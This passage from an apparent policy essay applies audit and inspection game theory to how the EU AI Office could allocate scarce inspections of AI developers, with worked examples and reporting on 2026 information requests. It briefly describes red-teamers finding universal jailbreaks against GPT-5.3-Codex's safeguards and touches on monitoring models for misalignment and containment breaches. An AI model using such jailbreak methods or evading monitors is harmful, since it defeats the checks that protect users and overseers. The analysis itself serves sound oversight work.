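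In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study a large population in which each member makes a claim about a private characteristic and can lie about it. One of their examples is a US benefit programme that pays only applicants who claim less than $2,000 in countable assets. The auditor announces how likely it is to audit each kind of claim. An audit always exposes a false claim, and the penalty is at least as large as the payment the claim brings. In the model, people who have several equally good responses to the audit plan choose the one that is worst for the auditor.

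People who cheat in this model all choose whichever false claim is worth most after allowing for the risk of an audit. Suppose a developer with a high-risk AI model saves €30 million by calling it medium-risk and €60 million by calling it low-risk, and would lose €200 million if an audit exposed the lie. The regulator must audit 15 percent of medium-risk claims and 30 percent of low-risk claims to remove the expected gain from lying. If it audits only the low-risk claims, dishonest developers will claim medium risk, and the auditors will find nothing wrong.

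Das and colleagues' main result is an efficient algorithm for finding an audit plan whose payoff is within any chosen margin of the best possible. There may be no plan that reaches the best possible payoff exactly. In their two-type example, everyone lies if the auditor checks fewer than a quarter of the valuable claims, and everyone tells the truth if it checks more. At exactly a quarter, people are indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and the auditor's worst-case payoff is 0.25. Just above a quarter, it is almost 1.875. The auditor should therefore go slightly over the threshold. In the five-developer example, the spare 0.1 inspections are better used to raise the chances of inspecting A, B and C slightly above their thresholds than to create a chance of inspecting D or E that is too small to deter them.

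They also prove that higher penalties and cheaper audits can only help the auditor. This result differs from the paradox of penalties because their auditor commits to a plan in advance. Under their assumptions, the auditor also gains nothing by waiting to see the claims before setting the audit probabilities. This requires a population so large that no single member affects the overall pattern of claims. With about a dozen frontier developers, one company's claim can change that pattern substantially.

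If the auditor doesn't know how common each characteristic is, a learning version of the algorithm adjusts the plan from round to round. The upper bound on its average shortfall, compared with the best fixed plan, halves each time the number of rounds quadruples, which is slow for a regulator that revises its plan once a year.

### Adding one inspection at a time

A regulator could also build its plan greedily, by repeatedly adding whichever inspection brings the most extra benefit. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that this method achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible result if the number of inspections is fixed, an extra inspection never reduces the total benefit, and each inspection adds less the more inspections the plan already contains.

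These conditions suit inspections meant to learn about weaknesses that developers share. For example, visiting developer A might reveal four such weaknesses, visiting B two of those four plus a fifth, and visiting C the other two plus a sixth. With two visits, the greedy method picks A and then either B or C, and finds five weaknesses, whereas visiting B and C would reveal all six.

Deterrence violates the third condition. The first seven tenths of an inspection given to A change nothing, but the eighth tenth prevents 10 units of harm. A greedy regulator allocating inspections a tenth at a time would see no benefit from giving the first tenth to any developer.

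The regulator could instead treat each developer's full threshold as one item and choose the items that prevent the most harm per inspection. With two inspections, this gives the best plan. With only 0.9 inspections, the regulator would pick B and then E, preventing 9 units of harm, although using 0.8 on A alone would prevent 10. A regulator choosing among a dozen developers can avoid this problem by having a computer compare all 4,096 possible selections.

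### A few leaders and a long tail

Tax authorities choose among millions of taxpayers and do not audit most of them in any given year. The most advanced AI developers are few enough that a regulator could contact all of them each year, but it may not have time to look at them closely.

With the 836 person-weeks a year estimated earlier, the AI Office's safety unit could check the documents of all twelve developers and run five of the 120 model tests. Or it could inspect three developers completely, with 56 person-weeks to spare.

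Reading a developer's documents does not deter it from skipping or weakening an evaluation if only the model test can reveal that it did so. The second plan gives the other nine developers good reason to think they will not be caught this year. A compromise would be to read everyone's documents and choose the five tests at random, but each test would then have only about a 4 percent chance of selection. That chance could deter a developer only from breaking provisions where it would gain very little compared with what it would lose if caught.

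Smaller developers outnumber the leaders, and many release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* gives two thresholds based on the computation used in training. A model that can generate language counts as general-purpose above 10²³ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), and the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. The Commission is reviewing the higher threshold, and a developer below it could still cause severe harm.

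Developers who release their models openly remain candidates for inspection. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that some open-source models are exempt from certain documentation duties, but their developers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk.

A small developer can be easier to deter individually than a large one. For a company with a turnover of €50 million, the EU's €15 million ceiling is 30 percent of a year's revenue. If the company saves €2 million by violating a provision, the fine would be the maximum and an inspection has an even chance of detecting the violation, the annual probability of inspection needed to deter it is 2 / (0.5 × 15), or about 0.27. But deterring twenty such companies would take more than five inspections a year, and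 each company might be responsible for little harm. Checks that take almost no effort are therefore well suited to small developers.

The Commission can order a developer to withdraw an open-weight model, but people who have already downloaded it will keep their copies. An inspection after release that finds a missed test can still lead to a fine and deter future violations, but it may be too late to contain the model. For a powerful open-weight model, one inspection before release could be worth several afterwards.

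### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office had to make this kind of allocation within weeks of gaining its powers, when it sent developers its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI Round-Up* (Wright, 2026), a bulletin from the law firm Fladgate, gives the same date, but a legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August.

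The later date can't be right for all of them, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported on 26 August that the requests had gone to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, also told reporters that the Commission had first used its powers that week.

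The Commission gave no sending date in its public confirmation on 1 September, so the 24 August date comes from the two lawyers' accounts, though the Commission's statements are consistent with it. The 29 August date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quotes.

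The requests covered two subjects, one of which was safety and security. According to Mondaq, these questions concerned protection against physical, human and AI-related threats, independent outside evaluations, and how developers monitor models once they are on the market. Wright reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had to explain how they test for cybersecurity risks, prevent their models from taking unauthorised actions, and respond when a model breaks containment.

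The other set of requests covered copyright and training data. Mondaq says that it went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal compliance talks with the Office, but that figure is probably the approximate total for both sets. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports the Commission's statement that the requests went to more than 30 companies, without limiting the figure to copyright. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said in October that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received safety questions and about 20 had received copyright questions.

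This division resembles the plan for leaders and the long tail based on the arithmetic. The Office could reach all the leading developers with ten letters, so it didn't have to choose among them. For the others, it picked the provision that requires a company to publish a summary of its training data. Anyone can see whether a company has done this, so detecting a violation is nearly certain and costs almost nothing. Publishing a summary also costs a company much less than running an extensive safety test, although it might hesitate if the summary would invite copyright lawsuits.

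It is harder to judge how well the safety questions work as inspections. A developer that ran a weak evaluation can describe it favourably, and officials reading the answer may not notice. The possible fine for a misleading answer helps only if someone can check the answer against other evidence. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on the companies' statements. Virkkunen told TVN24 that the models had become harder to evaluate, and that the Commission had sent its questions with guidance on how outside evaluations should work.

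By October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, according to Arab 48, which notes that receiving a request from the Commission does not establish that a company committed a violation. Virkkunen confirmed in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to a report summarised by Uuk, the questions covered how many safety incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The three organisations behind that month's open letter to EU leaders wanted the Commission to use its other powers where necessary, including evaluations, fines and removal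 from the market.

Sending a second round of questions to two companies narrows the search with little effort. But both had already disclosed incidents, and a company with the same weaknesses but no known incident would not have been questioned. The Office can correct for that only if it reserves some of its deeper inspections for developers with no known incidents.

### The dispute over concentration

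Chloé Touzet of SaferAI argues for concentrating on the most capable developers partly because there are few enforcement staff. She told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement, and that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The five-developer example supports her if the leading companies could do most of the harm and the Office can inspect them often and closely enough to change what they do. Her point about timing is another reason to concentrate inspections, because a developer that sees a serious inspection early may raise its estimate of q for later years.

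Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned against following the headlines when deciding which harms count. Uuk reports that in November, after this warning, the members of the Act's Advisory Forum elected her as one of two co-chairs, representing non-commercial views.

A regulator could accept her argument and still concentrate inspections on a few developers. Suppose D's model discriminates against job applicants, and a fuller assessment raises the harm from its violation from 2 units to 9. The best plan then replaces C with D and keeps A and B. It prevents 27 of the new total of 31 units with 1.8 inspections, whereas an even spread at 0.4 would prevent only 10. Her objection would matter more if the neglected harm were divided among many small developers, because no short list would then include most of it.

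Although Touzet and Lazaro Cabrera reach different conclusions, both want the regulator to estimate harm from more than the latest incident. Touzet warned Soares against ignoring biological risks and loss of control just because they had not yet produced a visible "warning shot". They disagree about how much weight to give severe harms that may never happen compared with violations of rights that may already be happening. The inspection models can't resolve this disagreement because they use the harm figures as inputs.

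It is unclear whose advice the Office followed in its August requests. About twice as many companies received copyright questions as safety questions, which suggests that the Office did not spend all its effort on the risks in the headlines. But if its staff spent ten times as long on each safety reply as on each copyright reply, safety would have taken about five sixths of the effort.

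## Choosing which provisions to check and how deeply

After choosing a developer, an inspector must choose which of its provisions to check, and many are too vague for the inspector to determine whether the developer has complied. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the frameworks of twelve companies and found that vague commitments made compliance difficult to judge. The median framework scored 18 percent on the paper's scale. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54 percent.

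Vague wording protects a violator even when an inspector uncovers all the facts. Suppose a developer gains €10 million by breaking a provision, would lose €100 million on detection, and has an even chance of being caught if inspected (d = 0.5). The deterrence threshold, the inspection probability above which the violation becomes unprofitable, is then 0.2. If the regulator could convince a court of the stricter reading only 30 percent of the time, d would fall to 0.15 and the threshold would rise to 0.67.

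### Making a commitment checkable

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to assess whether a company follows its safety framework. A reviewer can grade each commitment as written, translate it into controls (specific policies, procedures or technical measures) and check those, or rate how mature the company's processes are. The paper is about voluntary reviews, but a regulator faces the same choice.

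One commitment in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, shows how the three differ. When OpenAI rates a model "High" in cybersecurity, several safeguards apply. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside reader's summary, says that for large-scale use inside the company these "probably" include safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend).

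In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53 by releasing the model without the required misalignment safeguards. OpenAI replied that it needs these safeguards only if the model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), the safety report published with the model, calls the existing wording of OpenAI's safety framework "ambiguous".

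A reviewer who graded this commitment as written would have to choose between two readings of it. OpenAI fails under the Midas Project's reading, because it concedes that its monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for a report on safeguards against internal risks, but it passes under its own reading if the model lacks long-range autonomy. Homewood and colleagues note that this method takes few resources and that outsiders can easily follow the results. A reviewer can also use finer grades, such as "partially compliant", but these don't help when people disagree about what the company promised.

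The second method starts with an objective. In this example, the objective is that no model with High cyber ability enters large-scale internal use without adequate safeguards. The controls below are invented, and the right-hand column shows what the system card reveals about each.

| Control | Evidence in the system card |
|---|---|
| OpenAI records whether the model is High in cybersecurity | Yes, it treats the model as High |
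| A test for long-range autonomy has a pass mark fixed in advance | No, OpenAI relies on substitute tests and has no robust threshold |
| Monitoring covers all internal use | Partly, it covers all internal Codex use through the standard software |
| Monitoring can stop a harmful action before it takes effect | No, it reviews actions afterwards |
| OpenAI completes a safeguards report before large-scale internal use | The card mentions no such report |

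The controls narrow the dispute to whether a finding of low autonomy excuses OpenAI from the last two controls, but they don't settle that question. OpenAI's defence depends on the second control, where its evidence is weakest. The Midas Project likewise argued that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked the relevant autonomy.

Under the third method, a reviewer would rate OpenAI's process for measuring long-range autonomy on a five-level scale. At level two, a company has documented the process and can repeat it. At level three, which is often the target, it carries out the process consistently and has adequate measures of quality. OpenAI used repeatable tests and its Safety Advisory Group's judgement but lacked a robust threshold, so a reviewer might choose level two. The rating would show OpenAI what to improve, but not whether releasing this model broke a promise.

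Controls therefore suit a regulator that may have to defend a fine in court. Homewood and colleagues also use them in both of their more ambitious packages for companies. But in their account, the company or a firm it hires writes the controls, and whoever writes them could be tempted to make them easy. A regulator should at least be able to reject a control that a developer could satisfy without achieving the objective. Controls also need updating when developers reword their commitments.

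A control can be precise and still leave the developer an important choice. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the EU's Code of Practice specifies the steps at which developers must disclose something but lets them decide what is relevant. Her first example is that OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it tests for dangerous abilities, so that a model's reluctance to help can't hide what it is able to do.

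A control that requires developers to run a test should also specify how to score refusals, because otherwise two developers could both comply and get very different results. On one biology test in the GPT-5.3-Codex card, an earlier model, GPT-5.2-thinking, refused or gave a deliberately limited answer 30 percent of the time. Counting those responses as failures instead of successes could lower its score by 30 percentage points.

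### Scoring each provision

Once provisions are checkable, the regulator can score them on four quantities: the harm from a violation, the developer's gain from it (b), the detection probability (d) and the staff time an inspection takes. Multiplying the deterrence threshold by the staff time per inspection gives the average staff time needed each year to make the developer comply. The invented example below assumes that the developer loses €100 million if a violation of any provision is detected.

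| Provision | Harm if broken | Gain (€ million) | d | Person-weeks per inspection | Threshold | Person-weeks a year to deter | Harm prevented per person-week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a summary of training data | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Monitor models used inside the company | 15 | 10 | 0.5 | 6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 12.5 |
| Protect model weights from theft | 30 | 20 | 0.5 | 12 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 6.3 |
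| Test for hacking ability before release | 20 | 30 | 0.6 | 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 2 |

The hacking test ranks second by harm but last by harm prevented per week. Deterring violations of the other three provisions would take about six person-weeks a year in total, while the hacking test alone would take ten. Vague wording can also change the ranking. If d for internal monitoring fell to 0.15, as in the court example, deterrence would take 4 weeks instead of 1.2, and checking weight protection would become the better use of time.

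Real figures for these columns are scarce. For harm, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. An accident that killed 100 people would count under SB 53 but not under OpenAI's definition, so a regulator that used a developer's scale could miss harms that the law covers.

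There is even less evidence about what developers gain by not complying. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that improving the security of its training and evaluation had taken "substantial engineering work". This suggests that skipping such work would save a lot, but it doesn't give a regulator a number to use.

Publication duties are the easiest to check, and software could do much of the checking. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, propose an automated inspector and argue that wrongly passing a violator is the worse error, because then nobody fixes the problem. But an inspector tuned to avoid that error will wrongly flag compliant developers more often, which raises the deterrence threshold. Software that gets all its information from the developer also can't tell whether a published summary is true.

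Checking evaluation duties by repeating the evaluations takes a lot of work. Outside testers spent 3,526 hours attacking GPT-5.3-Codex's system for blocking dangerous requests, which is about 88 person-weeks, or more than a tenth of the AI Office safety unit's estimated annual capacity. They found six "universal jailbreaks", methods that reliably got past the block on all six sample requests. But the UK's AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak with only about 10 hours of manual work. It succeeded on 78 percent of the institute's test requests when allowed up to 200 tries each.

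An inspector may therefore need far less time to find one failure than a developer needs to search for all of them. The card reports that more skilled groups found jailbreaks faster, while less skilled groups spent longer and reported none, so d depends heavily on who does the checking. But a jailbreak doesn't prove a violation. OpenAI disclosed these weaknesses and judged the remaining risk acceptable, so an inspector would still need a provision stating how much resistance to attack is enough.

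Security duties are hard to judge from documents. The GPT-5.3-Codex card covers them in a short passage that lists general measures such as access control and monitoring. The passage mentions protecting the weights behind ChatGPT agent, a different product, so OpenAI may have copied the text from an earlier report. To learn whether the measures work, an inspector would have to watch staff follow procedures, read system logs and try to break in.

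Such access creates its own risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also describe an Amazon Web Services insider who found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's customer data. Decisions about how deeply to inspect security provisions should account for the chance that an inspection helps someone steal the model.

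### Combining shallow and deep checks

The regulator can check the same provision at different depths. Homewood and colleagues sort evidence into four tiers, from organisation charts and board minutes to tests on the model itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited audit, which the paper recommends as a baseline for frontier AI generally, and the highest is continuous checking designed to withstand deception.

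To see when a deeper check is worth the extra work, consider the hacking test from the table. Suppose reading the developer's records takes 2 person-weeks and catches 20 percent of violations, while testing the model takes 20 person-weeks and catches 60 percent. If the developer would gain €30 million by violating the commitment and lose €100 million if caught, it complies when its overall chance of getting caught is at least 30 percent.

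Reading the records every year can't achieve that. Testing the model in half of all years can, at an average of 10 person-weeks. It is cheaper still to read the records every year and test the model about one year in five:

0.2 + (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.21) ≈ 0.30.

This takes about 6.2 person-weeks a year on average. It assumes the test is just as good at catching violations that the records did not reveal.

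If the gain were only €15 million, reading the records three years in four would be enough to deter a violation and would take 1.5 person-weeks a year, compared with 5 for testing alone. Inspectors should therefore use shallow checks for provisions that save developers little, and keep the more time-consuming tests for provisions where records alone can't deter a violation. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI plans a similar mix in its own evaluations, with cheap, scalable tests and less frequent "Deep Dives".

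### How much a partial check covers

Suppose a developer has n provisions and the regulator picks m of them at random each year. The chance of finding a particular violation in one year is dm/n. If the violation lasts, the chance of finding it within T yearly rounds is

1 − (1 − dm/n)^T.

With 20 provisions, 8 checks a year and d = 0.8, the regulator has a 32 percent chance of finding the violation in one year and a 68.6 percent chance within three.

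The formula assumes that the regulator makes a fresh random choice of provisions each year, that the violation leaves evidence, and that missing the violation once doesn't make missing it again more likely. If the regulator always checked the same eight provisions, it would have a 99 percent chance of finding a violation among those eight within three years and no chance of finding one among the other twelve.

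Inspections may also miss the same violations every time. Suppose an inspection always catches four fifths of possible violations but its method can never reveal the rest. The chance of detection in a single year is still 32 percent, but over three years it is 63 percent, instead of the 68.6 percent it would be if misses were independent from year to year, and it can never exceed 80 percent. Changing the method or the inspectors from time to time would help. A developer may also learn from earlier rounds what inspectors overlook, which could make d fall from year to year. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) allows for such learning by letting the audited party's reports depend on what it has observed of past audits.

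The regulator can use the formula to choose between checking many provisions briefly and checking a few thoroughly. If halving the time spent on each provision let it check 16 instead of 8 and reduced the detection probability d from 0.8 to 0.5, the yearly chance of finding the violation would rise from 32 to 40 percent. If d fell to 0.3, the chance would drop to 24 percent. Checking twice as many provisions is better if d stays above half its original value.

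### Sampling records within one provision

Some provisions cover many events. A developer might promise that a person will review every serious alert from its monitoring system within a day. If there were 200 such alerts, an inspector could check a random sample of the records.

If ten of the 200 reviews were late or missing, the inspector would have to read about 51 records for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one was bad, the inspector would need to read 190. The share of records that are bad matters much more than the total number. With 2,000 records, 100 of them bad, a sample of 58 is enough.

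Sampling is therefore a good way to find recurring failures but a poor way to find rare ones. If one ignored alert could allow a model to escape, the inspector should read every record in the most serious category and sample the rest. These figures assume that the inspector recognises every bad record in the sample. With an 80 percent chance of recognising each one, the inspector would find a problem in the sample of 51 about 90 percent of the time instead of 95.

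The inspector also needs a complete list of records to sample from. A developer could pass any sample by deleting the ten embarrassing records first, so the inspector should compare the list with the monitoring system's logs.

### Violations move to whatever nobody checks

The analysis so far assumes that the developer treats each provision separately. In practice, the same safety team may carry out several of the tests, and under pressure it will save time where neglect is least likely to harm the company. In *Audit Games* (2013), as in the later model with several inspectors, the violator picks its target after learning the inspection plan. Das and colleagues compare audit probabilities to road tolls, which divert traffic onto other routes.

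Suppose a developer must test each model for hacking ability, help with biological weapons and resistance to human control. Skipping these tests would save €30 million, €25 million and €20 million respectively. The developer loses €100 million if it is caught, and d is 0.6. If the regulator uses its one inspection a year on hacking, the developer runs that test and saves €45 million by skipping the other two.

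The regulator has checked hacking twice as often as it needed to. An inspection probability of 0.5 is enough for hacking and 0.42 is enough for the biological test, which leaves 0.08 for the third, less than the 0.33 needed to deter the developer from skipping it. If better methods raised d to 0.75, the three thresholds would fall to 0.4, 0.33 and 0.27, and one inspection a year would be just enough to cover them all.

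Every important provision therefore needs some chance of inspection, and deterrence requires more than a token chance. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) reaches a similar result for people who manipulate the information an algorithm uses to judge them. Each item of information that auditors check has its own deterrence threshold. If the audits are hidden, people respond to the inspection probability they expect.

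### A worked-out game about deleted data

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the full game for a single provision. European and Chinese privacy laws let people demand that companies delete their data, but a model trained on that data keeps traces of it. Retraining a large model from scratch costs too much, so companies use "machine unlearning", which alters the model to remove most of the data's influence.

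The company chooses how thoroughly to delete the data, expressed as a number ε. At zero, the altered model is statistically indistinguishable from one never trained on the data, and higher values mean weaker deletion. More thorough deletion makes the model less accurate. The loss of accuracy equals Gη²/ε, where η is the share of the training data to delete and G depends on the model.

The auditor chooses how many tests to run, m, and pays c for each. A single test misses the remaining traces with probability e^(−ε), so m independent tests find them with probability 1 − e^(−mε). One failed test is enough for a fine, p, and an order to delete the data to a minimum standard. The auditor values fine income, low costs and thorough deletion. When the company can't see how many tests to expect, the auditor can't influence its choice of ε, and it does best to run

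m = (1/ε) × ln(pε/c)

tests, or none if ε is below c/p.

Lin and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one equilibrium. The table shows the solution to their equations with the values from their simulations, which are G = 2,000, a fine of 20, a test cost of 1 and a minimum standard of ε = 0.1.

| Share of data to delete | Company's ε | Number of tests | Chance of a fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.084 | 6.2 | 40% |
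| 5% | 0.141 | 7.4 | 64% |
| 10% | 0.167 | 7.2 | 70% |
| 20% | 0.175 | 7.2 | 71% |

As deletion requests increase, the company deletes less thoroughly. The auditor at first responds with more tests, but it runs fewer when both the volume of requests and the fine are high, because poor deletion is easier to detect. Lin and colleagues call this the unlearning audit paradox. The effect is tiny with these values, since the number of tests never falls more than 3 percent below its peak.

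Higher fines make the company delete more thoroughly in this game, but with diminishing returns. The paradox of penalties doesn't arise, because this auditor values the income from fines.

The auditor's overall payoff is always higher if it announces the number of tests beforehand than if it keeps the number secret. But if it cares enough about income relative to thorough deletion, it announces fewer tests than it would have run in secret, and the company deletes less thoroughly. In the simulations, announcing the number raised the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549 percent over that of an auditor that ignores the company's strategy, though a percentage that large may mean only that the comparison payoff was close to zero.

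The evidence for the model comes from a program with 7,850 parameters that recognises handwritten digits. It supports the assumed shape of the trade-off between deletion and accuracy, but it doesn't test how companies or auditors behave. Lin and colleagues also find their predictions consistent with regulators increasing audits in Europe and reducing them in China. Two cases are weak support, particularly since the researchers expect many deletion requests in China but don't measure how many there are.

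The model also has no pass mark. In the first row of the table, the company deletes data more thoroughly than the minimum standard requires but has a 40 percent chance of a fine, because any remaining trace can cause it to fail a test. A regulator using such tests would have to state how much trace it tolerates and set the test to match. Otherwise, it would punish companies that met its own standard.

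## Deciding when to inspect and what to keep secret

A developer usually knows when an inspector has visited. If it also knows how many visits the regulator can make, it can work out when none remain. The mathematician Melvin Dresher studied this problem for arms control. In his game, an inspector spreads a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of periods, and the inspected party counts the visits and chooses when to commit a single violation.

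### When the developer can count the visits

The smallest case has two half-years and one inspection. An inspection always finds a violation committed in the same half-year, and nothing can reveal the violation after that half-year ends. The inspector scores +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if there is none. The developer's score is the negative of the inspector's.

If the inspector uses its inspection in the first half-year, the developer can safely violate in the second. If the inspector saves it, the developer knows that it will face an inspection in the second half-year and complies. The inspector's scores for the choice in the first half-year are therefore:

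| | Developer violates now | Developer waits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects now | +1 | −1 |
| Inspector saves the inspection | −1 | 0 |

Suppose the inspector inspects in the first half-year with probability p. Against a developer that violates now, it scores p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. Against one that waits, it averages −p. These are equal when p = 1/3, and the inspector then averages −1/3 whatever the developer does. With any other p, the developer could hold the inspector's average below −1/3. If p were 1/2, for example, the developer would wait, and the inspector would average −1/2.

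The inspector saves its inspection two times out of three because an unused inspection still deters violations. It does badly overall because the developer can see when the inspection has been used. If the developer couldn't tell, the inspector could pick either half-year at random and would be as likely to catch a violation as to miss it, for an average of 0. Checks that a developer doesn't notice are therefore more useful than visible ones. A regulator could, for instance, test a released model through ordinary customer accounts.

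von Stengel solves the game for any number of periods n and inspections m. Let f be the developer's net loss if the inspector catches it, divided by its gain if it gets away with the violation. The inspector should inspect in the current period with probability

p = s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m), where s(n, m) = Σ C(n, i) f^(m−i), summed from i = 0 to m.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n. The developer's expected gain, as a share of the gain from a successful violation, is C(n − 1, m) / s(n, m). The next table applies these formulas to a year of four quarters. The columns with f = 4 match the earlier example, in which a violation gains the developer €200 million and detection costs it €1 billion, so a detected violation leaves a net loss of €800 million.

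| Inspections available for four quarters | Chance of inspecting in the first quarter (f = 1) | Developer's expected gain (f = 1) | Chance of inspecting in the first quarter (f = 4) | Developer's expected gain (f = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 13% | 38% |
| 2 | 36% | 27% | 18% | 8% |
| 3 | 47% | 7% | 20% | 0.6% |

With one inspection and f = 4, the inspector has a one in eight chance of visiting in each of the first three quarters and a five in eight chance of visiting in the last. When the penalty is large, even a small risk of inspection each quarter does much to deter violations, so the inspector does better to hold the inspection in reserve.

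The inspection probabilities don't depend on how many violations the developer plans or has already got away with. This helps because an inspector rarely knows what happened in the quarters it skipped. Von Stengel proves that this property requires a penalty proportional to the gain from each violation. Fines based on turnover don't meet this condition exactly, so a real regulator could use these probabilities only as an approximation.

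The games so far assume that the inspector is glad to catch a violation, but a real regulator would prefer that none had occurred. Von Stengel therefore also solves a version in which the inspector loses something even when it catches the violator. Suppose that in the game with two half-years, this loss is half as large as the loss from a missed violation. As in the one-period game, changing the inspector's payoffs affects only the developer's behaviour. The inspector still inspects in the first half-year with probability 1/3, but the developer now violates in that half-year with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3. The inspector's average loss rises to 2/3.

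If the inspector commits in advance to the same one-in-three chance of visiting in the first half-year, its average loss halves to 1/3. The developer then violates only if that visit happens, and only after seeing that the inspector has no inspections left.

The regulator can avoid running out of inspections by fixing their frequency instead of their number, an idea von Stengel raises for future treaties. With f = 1, an independent 50 percent chance of inspection in each half-year makes a violation unprofitable in both. This still uses one inspection on average, but the developer no longer learns anything by counting visits.

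Because inspections are drawn independently each quarter, the workload varies, and this variation is easier to absorb across many developers. With f = 4, each developer needs a 20 percent chance of inspection each quarter. Twelve developers would then require an average of 9.6 inspections a year, and capacity for 15 would be enough in about 98 years out of 100. A regulator that promised each developer exactly one inspection a year would carry out 12, and each developer could expect to gain about €75 million from a well-timed violation.

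### Fixed dates or random ones

American restaurant inspectors arrive unannounced, while airlines must check their aircraft every 400 to 600 flight hours. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) explains why both arrangements can make sense.

In their model, a firm's quality is either high or low and changes at random, but effort makes high quality more likely. The firm earns money from its reputation, and an inspection reveals its true quality to everyone. Effort pays at a given moment only if the next inspection is likely to come before quality changes again. Specifically, the average of e^(−(r+λ)T) must be at least h, where T is the time until the next inspection, r is the rate at which the firm discounts future income, λ is the rate at which quality changes, and h rises with the cost of effort.

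Suppose r + λ = 1 per year and h = 0.5. With fixed dates, the firm is most tempted to slack just after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away. To keep it working even then, the regulator must inspect again within 8.3 months. For the rest of the cycle, the firm's incentive to work is stronger than necessary. Random inspections keep that incentive constant because the expected wait is always the same, and one inspection a year on average is enough.

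Some random inspections come soon after the last one, when there is little new to learn. A regulator that values information for its own sake, for instance to warn the public of a hazard, may do better to wait. Varas and colleagues show that the best plan for such a regulator may begin with a "holiday" without inspections. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms at once and puts the others in a pool for random inspection. All four plans below give the firm in this example just enough reason to keep working.

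| Plan | Average time between inspections |
|---|---|
| Random throughout | 12 months |
| No inspections for 3 months, then 28% of firms at once and the rest at random | 11.6 months |
| No inspections for 6 months, then 65% of firms at once and the rest at random | 10.2 months |
| Fixed dates | 8.3 months |

A three-month holiday from inspection after each visit adds little to the number of inspections, so a regulator can grant one without losing much deterrence.

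Varas and colleagues find that random timing is best when effort is costly for the firm and the regulator cares mainly about incentives. Fixed dates are best when the regulator mainly wants information and the firm has its own good reasons to maintain quality, or when inspections are cheap and the information is valuable. By this reasoning, an AI regulator should make surprise checks on whether staff follow the rules for handling model weights, since a developer could relax those rules after a visit and restore them before the next. Measuring what a model can do is more like the aircraft check, so the regulator could schedule it by the amount of training or for each major release, much as aircraft checks depend on flight hours instead of months.

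The timing of inspections matters less when evidence lasts. If a developer must keep complete records of every safety test, an inspector who reads them each January can find a test the developer missed in any month. Record-keeping rules can therefore make a predictable schedule safer, provided the developer can't alter the records before the visit.

The model also assumes a binding policy and a firm that cares more about its reputation than about fines. Without a binding policy, Wagner and Knoepfle favour predictable inspections. In their best equilibrium, the regular inspection cycle stops while a firm admits it isn't complying.

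Some field evidence suggests that random inspections work. Varas and colleagues cite an experiment by Levine and others (2012), in which companies that American workplace-safety officials had inspected at random had 9.4 percent fewer injuries than companies they hadn't inspected. Random selection makes the comparison fair, but the experiment compared inspection with no inspection, so it doesn't show whether visits on fixed dates would have reduced injuries less.

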